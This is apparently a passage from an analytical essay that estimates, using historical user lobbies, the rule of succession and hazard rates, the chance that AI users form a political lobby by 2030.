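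A strong legal claim can make a lobby less necessary, as it did for American players when the Supreme Court ruled on violent games in 2011. A legal claim is therefore not a condition for organizing, though it can help users win.

### When the supplier is the threat

Gun owners, crypto holders and ride-hailing customers mainly faced threats from government, so the companies that supplied them were natural allies, while owners of broken tractors and players of discontinued games faced threats from their suppliers.

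Whether users are allied with their supplier or in dispute with it makes a large difference to funding. Crypto's political committees had roughly $260 million available for the 2026 midterms, according to Grigera Naón. The computer repairers who went to the Justice Department in 2012 could not afford a $2 million lawsuit, and Stop Killing Games had no American budget when it lost in California. Users in dispute with a supplier need another sponsor. Repair shops became one because they make money when owners can get parts, but few businesses make money from keeping a discontinued game running.

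A supplier can also act faster. Uber got New York to drop its cap in six days, while the repair campaign took eight years to get from its first electronics bill to its first laws. But a fast campaign can still fail, as TikTok's appeal did. Google also used its own services to urge Australians to oppose a law that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*. Australia passed the law anyway, in February 2021.

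A hostile supplier can give users quick results by reversing its decision. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it. But it removed the model again six months later, so such a concession gives users little protection compared with a law.

Users in dispute with a supplier have one political advantage. Culpepper and Thelen point out that people who depend on an electricity company want the state to limit its prices, so politicians can side with consumers against the supplier. Repair laws fit this pattern and have passed with support from both parties. Users threatened by the state lack this advantage, because they have to persuade politicians to give up something the politicians wanted to do.

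Disputes with suppliers also affect fewer people. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). According to research that Lai cites, users are more likely to protest together when leaving is hard. A state ban can close off every supplier at once, but when one company withdraws a product, most customers can go to a competitor. The people left to protest are those who can't easily switch, such as a farmer who already owns the company's tractor.

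How long a user lobby lasts depends more on who keeps funding it than on where the threat comes from. Uber's riders had no organization left when the cap came back in 2018. The repair coalition has lasted 13 years because its members' businesses depend on the result, and the NRA had dues and clubs. Stand With Crypto has lasted three years, but nobody knows whether it could survive without Coinbase's support.

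### The limits of so few cases

The conditions often occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Gun owners, cyclists and radio amateurs all had a threat, an identity and clubs. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and 21 cases can cover at most a third of them. To learn what clubs contribute, for example, a researcher would need pairs of groups that differed only in whether they had clubs. Amateur and CB radio users come closest, but the amateurs had also invested more skill in their hobby and faced a much more serious threat.

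Some results depend on disputed dates. According to the NRA's own history, its legislative division of 1934 mailed out facts about bills but did "not yet lobby directly". If only direct lobbying counts, the political arm dates from 1975, 64 years after the first threat. That would weaken the finding that the intervals from first threat are short, although the intervals from mass use would still vary more.

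The cases are also not fully independent. Repair shops copied a law that independent garages had won, and motorists took over the campaign for good roads that cyclists had begun. When one group learns from another, their two cases provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

Calling any condition necessary is also risky, because one clear exception would refute it. Outside technology, many groups for the elderly formed after Medicare gave them a new benefit, not after a threat. According to Wikisum's *The political economy of group membership*, an anonymous student's notes on a 1985 article by the political scientist John Mark Hansen, he holds that no conditions are sufficient for a group to form and that the many necessary ones depend heavily on circumstances.

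### Four kinds of AI user

AI users differ too much to score as one group. Hobbyists here are people who run or modify AI models on their own computers. Many people fit in more than one column.

| Condition | Companion users | People who use AI for paid work | Hobbyists | Casual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to something they have | Yes, carried out | Partly, as companies retire models and features | Not now; a state bill in 2024 | No |
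| Money at stake | Low | High for some | Moderate | Very low |
| Shared identity | Strong in a small group | Weak | Fairly strong | None |
| Clubs or meeting places | Online only | Professional bodies, but not for AI users | Online forums and code-sharing sites | None |
| Paying sponsor | None | Possible | Companies and investors in 2024 | Industry groups that claim to speak for the public |
| Legal claim | Weak | Weak | Some, as in Montana | Weak |

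**Companion users** face the clearest threat and have the strongest feelings. Wu found 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, and 28 percent mentioned that nothing else could replace it. Only 2 percent of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, so few of these users were discussing how to leave. Posting rose around each removal and then fell, which is consistent with threats driving protest.

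GPT-4o's supporters also had an opponent to unite against. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model badly aligned and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." The NRA used hostility from outsiders in its editorials to strengthen gun owners' identity, and GPT-4o's supporters could do the same. They lack money, because OpenAI, which supplies the model, is also the threat to it, and no other business depends on GPT-4o as repair shops depend on spare parts. They most resemble vapers, who are committed and well connected online but have little money.

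**People who use AI for paid work** have more money at stake, but most can switch to another model. Only 11 percent of the posts that gave a reason mentioned personalized help with work, study or other tasks, or a shared history with the model. Some people still lose a lot. Lai quotes a creative professional who called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

In a newer dispute, users again chose to appeal to the company. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes on December 11. A petition called *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep the older mode alongside its replacement, because people rely on it for work, study and accessibility.

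Professional associations already have members and dues, so they could take up AI users' causes with few new resources. But many of their members see AI as a threat to their jobs, and organizations of teachers and professors are already funding a group that opposes the AI industry. Small businesses built on one company's AI model are more likely to lobby for access, as repair shops did.

AI hobbyists resemble the early radio amateurs. They have technical skills, their own equipment and places to exchange advice, and in 2024 companies and investors paid for a campaign on their side. They face no current threat, since California's governor vetoed the bill that worried them. A serious attempt to stop people from downloading open models would give them nearly every condition that the older lobbies had. It would bring back the same corporate allies too, so the hobbyists might not control the resulting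 organization.

**Casual users** meet almost none of the conditions. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes the QuitGPT boycott as youth-led. The boycott can ask people to leave because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes or homework can find another one in minutes. Users who can leave that easily have little reason to pay dues to an organization that would defend their access.

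## Turning the cases into a forecast for AI users

Anyone could check whether the three events below have happened by their deadline of December 31, 2030. "AI users will organize" is too vague to forecast, because the campaign to save GPT-4o already meets a loose reading of it but falls well short of a strict one.

| Event | What must happen by the deadline | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Short mass campaign | Within 90 days, a million people in one country or the EU sign or send a message asking officials to keep an AI product or feature available | Appeals to a company alone |
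| Company-funded user organization | A standing group signs up 100,000 people as AI users, gets most of its money from AI suppliers or their investors, and lobbies or grades candidates | A list of people who support the AI industry for other reasons |
| Lasting member-funded lobby | A group gets most of its income, and at least $100,000 a year, from individual AI users, and has a political arm that goes on to last five years | A general consumer or digital rights group |

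Build American AI doesn't count as a company-funded user organization, because it did not recruit people as users of AI. The income threshold for a member-funded lobby is low. The richest of the 52 vapers' groups took in more than $150,000 a year. If a lobby appears in 2030, nobody will know until 2035 whether it lasted.

### How choosing only organized cases inflates the rate

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, turns a small number of cases into a probability. If an event happened in s of n past cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

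(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Before seeing any cases, Laplace assumed that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. After s successes in n cases, each rate p gets a weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the weighted average of p is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a handful of cases can never produce a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

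Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster remembers five groups of technology users, all of which organized. The rule gives 6/7, or 86 percent. If the forecaster then finds 15 more groups that never organized, the same five successes give 6/22, or 27 percent.

The real counts behave in the same way.

| Cases counted | Lasting user lobbies | Chance for the next group |
|---|---|---|
| Only the groups that clearly built one | 6 of 6 | 88 percent |
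| All 21 groups | 6 of 21 | 30 percent |
| The 15 technologies in the wider sample | 5 of 15 | 35 percent |
| The same 15, counting supplier-led lobbies | 7 of 15 | 47 percent |
| All 21 groups plus 80 more products without a lobby (invented) | 6 of 101 | 7 percent |

The last row matters because the list leaves out hundreds of products whose users probably never organized. Few of those products faced a serious threat, so leaving them out has less effect on a rate calculated only for threatened groups. The forecast below uses such a rate.

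*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) showed how the same mistake misled experts on economic development. Many had studied a few fast-growing countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that the governments kept labor unions weak, and concluded that repressing labor helped an economy grow. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a much wider set of developing countries, they accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

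The East Asian countries in that comparison were chosen by region. But East Asian economies grew much faster than others on average, so this had nearly the same effect as choosing them for their growth rates. Choosing technologies because their users made news has the same fault.

Cases in which users organized can still help test whether a condition is necessary. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* points out that researchers running such a test should often choose cases by their outcome. To test whether lobbies form only under threat, a researcher would look among lobbies for one that formed without a threat. All 12 groups with a political arm had faced a threat at some point, but we can't tell from this how often threatened groups organize.

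### Groups that may still organize

The rule of succession counts 3D printer owners and e-reader owners as the same kind of failure. But e-reader owners faced their first serious threat in 2009 and printer owners didn't face theirs until 2023, so the printer owners have had much less time to organize. Leaving them out would be no better, because it would discard the evidence that they didn't organize in three years.

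A hazard rate solves this by counting years instead of groups. It is the chance that a group which has not yet organized will do so in the next year:

hazard rate = number of groups that organized / total years that all groups spent waiting.

The yearly rate is the number of groups that formed a political arm after their first serious threat, divided by the total years that groups went without one after that threat. Printer owners add 3 years to that total and e-reader owners add 17. The calculation excludes satellite dish owners because their lobby came before the threat. The other 11 groups with a political arm waited 51 years in total, using the longer interval where dates are disputed, except that the gun owners' political arm is dated to the mid-1920s. The six threatened groups with no political arm have waited 70 years so far. Together, that is 11 political arms in 121 years of waiting,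 or about 9 percent a year. Dating the gun owners' political arm to 1975 would lower the rate to 6.5 percent.

Users who organize mostly do so within five years of a threat, a pattern that a single annual rate hides. In those first five years, eight groups organized over a combined 63 years of waiting, or 12.7 percent a year. After that, three organized over a combined 58 years, or about 5 percent a year.

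The chance that users organize within several years is 1 minus the product of the chances that they don't organize in each year. At 12.7 percent a year, the chance is 24 percent over two years and 42 percent over four.

### A worked estimate to the end of 2030

The estimate is for the lasting member-funded lobby, the hardest of the three events to bring about. In its simplest form it is

chance of a serious threat × chance of organizing in time, given the threat.

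AI users have already faced serious threats by the standard used for the other cases, but each affected a small share of them. This calculation therefore counts only a bill that passes a legislative chamber, or a final rule, that would take an AI product or one of its main uses away from at least a tenth of US adults who use AI. A ban in California alone would be just about large enough.

A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of such a threat is 40 percent, but this is a judgment because no past rate gives the figure. Many voters dislike AI, and some bills would restrict it severely. A September 2026 petition, Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, asks Congress to support an AI Kill Switch Act and a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which it describes as a pause on advanced development. But as the petition describes them, both bills target developers and future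 systems, not chatbots people already use. Even critics of chatbots tend not to seek a ban. The model law in Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* would regulate chatbots without outlawing them.

If the threat comes, it will on average come halfway through the four years, leaving two years to organize. The chance of a political arm within two years is 24 percent. Six of the 12 groups with a political arm built a lasting lobby of their own, so half of that 24 percent, or 12 percent, is the chance of a lasting lobby. The first estimate is therefore

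40 percent × 12 percent = about 5 percent.

This leaves out people who have already lost something. GPT-4o's users faced their first serious threat in August 2025 and could still found a lobby even if no broad threat ever comes. The chance of that is about 7.5 percent, based on users of other products that a company can change or withdraw remotely, as the next part of the calculation explains. The general rates would give 42 percent over four years, halved to 21 percent, which is too high because those rates come partly from gun owners and radio amateurs, who had clubs and long-lasting hobbies. There is a 60 percent chance that no broad threat arrives, so GPT-4o's users add 60 percent × 7.5 percent, or 4.5 points, bringing the total to about 9 percent.

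### How the answer changes with the reference class

Each row of the table uses a different set of past cases, but all rows use the same 40 percent chance of a broad threat. The third column shows the chance that a threatened group ever builds a lasting lobby, estimated with the rule of succession. For all threatened groups, that chance is 35 percent, and the chance of building one within two years is 12 percent, or about a third of that. The other rows assume the same ratio.

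| Reference class | Lasting lobbies | Chance of ever building one | Chance within two years of a threat | Multiplied by 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All threatened groups | 6 of 18 | 35 percent | 12 percent | 5 percent |
| Users of products a company can change or withdraw from a distance | 0 of 6 | 12.5 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| Hobbyists | 4 of 8 | 50 percent | 17 percent | 7 percent |

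The six groups in the middle row are ride-hailing customers, smartphone owners, social media users, e-reader owners, satellite dish owners and the game players of 2024. Four years, rather than two, would cover about 60 percent of their eventual 12.5 percent, which gives the 7.5 percent for GPT-4o's users. The hobbyists are gun owners, cyclists, early motorists, radio amateurs, dish owners, 3D printer owners and both groups of game players.

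A chatbot user belongs in the middle row, but someone who runs open models on a home computer fits the bottom row much better, and the two rows differ by a factor of four. This is the reference class problem: every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which class to use. AI users as a group are a single case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can't solve the problem for a single case, though they can greatly reduce it for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, as an insurer does.

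Narrower classes are more similar to the target but contain fewer cases. One more lasting lobby in the middle row would double its rate from 12.5 to 25 percent, while one more among all threatened groups would only raise the rate from 35 to 40 percent. A forecaster can also easily define a narrow class by its outcome without meaning to. The class "users with a devoted minority who would lose their health or main pastime", which seems to fit companion users, came from looking at what the successful groups had in common, and nobody has searched as hard for devoted minorities among the users who stayed quiet.

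*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes over such bias often turn out to be about the right frame of comparison. The same is likely true of disputes about AI users. Someone who thinks they will organize as gun owners did and someone who thinks they will be as passive as microwave owners may agree on every date in the tables but disagree about which group is the right comparison.

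### When base rates beat a closer look

Psychologists call reasoning from a reference class the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. Two forecasters were asked whether North Korea would test a missile in the next three months. One took the inside view and considered how the country's leader behaves when he feels ignored, while the other took the outside view and noted that the last test of that kind had been two years earlier. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) uses these answers to introduce the best large-scale evidence on the subject.

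Karvetski and colleagues trained software to estimate whether a forecaster's written explanation used a comparison class, then applied it to tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Among 485 forecasters in 2019, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18. In tournaments from earlier in the decade, it was 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records. Squaring these correlations shows that the habit accounted for about 3 percent of the differences in accuracy in 2019 and 10 percent in the earlier tournaments. The link is modest, and it may be partly because careful people both look up base rates and do other things well. Forecasters who weighed opposing arguments were also more accurate, by about the same margin. The researchers acknowledge that insight into an unusual decision-maker will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude class of cases that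 don't belong together.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives less weight to the outside view. It ranks the outside view twelfth of 15 things associated with successful forecasting in those tournaments, behind knowledge of the subject and time spent thinking. But a one-hour training course that taught base rates among other skills ranks seventh, so the two factors partly overlap.

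*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports an experiment closer to the present problem, in which experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. When experts listed similar past cases and an administrator derived the forecast from their lists, accuracy rose to 46 percent. It reached 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Analogies helped, but a method that is wrong more than half the time doesn't justify much confidence in a forecast built on 21 cases.

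The method also depends on who chooses the analogies and how they describe the target. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", asking experts with different viewpoints to nominate similar cases. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling something an alarm invites people to think of false alarms, just as asking which past lobbies AI users resemble would bring mostly lobbies to mind.

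Some recent forecasts about AI seem to count against base rates, though the record is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for one difficult mathematics test was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7, though the forecasters underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 points.

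Todd says he erred by placing many of his forecasts halfway between the slower trend in AI progress before 2024 and the faster one that began that year, which then continued. But he also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. A new lobby depends on people, money and legislatures, so it is more likely to develop at the pace of AI's economic effects than at the pace of its progress on mathematics tests.

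Base rates are most useful when a forecaster has many comparable cases and no strong information about the one at hand, which is the situation with AI users now. If a legislature passed an AI ban, its details would quickly become more informative than the history of earlier technologies such as the bicycle.

### How AI differs from the older technologies

Each difference below changes one part of the 9 percent estimate. The sizes are judgments, and a reader who disagrees can replace them.

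**Faster adoption** probably affects the estimate very little. ChatGPT reached mass use within a few months of its release, but the date of mass use hardly predicted when other groups organized. Rapid growth brings a technology to lawmakers' attention sooner, which slightly raises the chance of a threat by 2030. It also gives users less time to form clubs before the threat.

**Organized opponents** raise the chance of a threat more. The older technologies had critics too, but few faced standing groups with tens of millions of dollars to spend on elections. A volunteer campaign on Action Network, *No AI money in politics*, also asks politicians to refuse money from the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Adoption and opposition together justify raising the chance of a broad threat from 40 to 50 percent. Opponents would also make it harder for a user lobby to win, but the event being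 forecast doesn't require the lobby to win.

**The variety of uses** makes AI users harder to unite. A programmer's coding assistant, a lonely teenager's companion chatbot and a student's essay helper may all run on the same model, but a law restricting companions would not affect the programmer. Gun owners, by contrast, all owned the same kind of product. This difference justifies cutting the chance of a lasting lobby forming after a broad threat by a third, from 12 to 8 percent. It doesn't lower the chance for GPT-4o's users, who are already one group with a shared complaint.

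The forecast needs no further adjustment for **easy switching** between assistants. The low rate for products that companies control already reflects it, and it matters much less in a fight over a law. Switching may become harder as assistants store years of personal history, in which case that rate would be too low.

AI tools reduce the work of organizing. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* reports that about ten million Americans have used Resistbot, a chatbot that helps people write to their representatives. A Belgian union uses AI to sort hundreds of emails from members each day. The 52 vapers' groups had the equivalent of four full-time employees among them. With such tools, a staff that small could answer members, track bills in 50 states and draft testimony.

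However, these tools don't supply the money or the audience. On Resistbot, the September petition about the two bills had 135 signers toward a goal of 250, and another, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, had 1,577. Both call for more regulation, so easier organizing helps AI's critics too. If everyone can send a polished letter, officials may give letters less weight, as congressional staff already do with form emails. Raising the chance of a lasting lobby by a quarter to account for these tools seems enough.

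With these changes, the chance of a broad threat followed by a lobby is 50 percent × 8 percent × 1.25, or 5 percent. The chance of a lobby without a broad threat is 50 percent × 7.5 percent × 1.25, or just under 5 percent. The total is about 10 percent, compared with 9 percent before. The adjustments nearly cancel out, and the choice of reference class matters more than their combined effect.

### Estimates for the two easier events

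A short mass campaign is much more likely, at about 40 percent. If a broad threat comes, AI companies could appeal directly to their users, as Uber and TikTok did. They could reach hundreds of millions of people within hours, so getting a million messages sent would not be hard. The estimate in that case is 70 percent, not higher, because companies may prefer quiet lobbying or fear a backlash like the one TikTok met. Without a broad threat, the estimate is 10 percent, since the GPT-4o petition gained fewer than 24,000 signatures in a year and a half. Assuming even odds of a threat, the two estimates average 40 percent.

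There is about an even chance that a company-funded organization of AI users will form. In six earlier disputes, suppliers wanted the same result as their users and had a large stake in it. Suppliers set up or came to run a standing group in four (crypto, video recorders, satellite dishes and violent games) but not in the other two (ride-hailing and TikTok). The rule of succession gives 5/8, or 63 percent. That is probably too high, because these disputes were included partly because they made news. AI suppliers also disagree about regulation more than crypto companies did, and the 2026 elections gave them little reason to think their political money was well spent. But Build American AI already has a contact list, money and a candidate questionnaire, and would mainly need to start recruiting people as AI users.

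### Signs that should change the estimates

The signs below are public, and most have a clear date. The revised figures are calculated with the same arithmetic where the record is sufficient, and the rest are judgments.

| Sign | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| A chamber of Congress or of California's legislature passes a bill that would take a main use of AI from adults | Mass campaign 70 percent, lasting lobby about 15 percent |
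| A major chatbot asks its users to contact lawmakers | Mass campaign 80 percent, no change for the lasting lobby |
| A group with AI companies' money begins signing up chatbot users and grading candidates | Company-funded organization 90 percent |
| AI users pay for their own lobbyist, from dues or small donations | Lasting lobby 50 percent |
| The GPT-4o shutdown on OpenAI's programming interface in January 2027 brings little new protest | Lasting lobby 8 percent |
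| By the end of 2028, AI users have faced no broad threat and have no political arm | Lasting lobby 5 percent |

A users' group with a paid lobbyist would raise the estimate most because it would already have a political arm, and half of the past groups that had one built a lasting lobby of their own. Large petitions, like the one for Stop Killing Games, should hardly change the estimate for a lobby.
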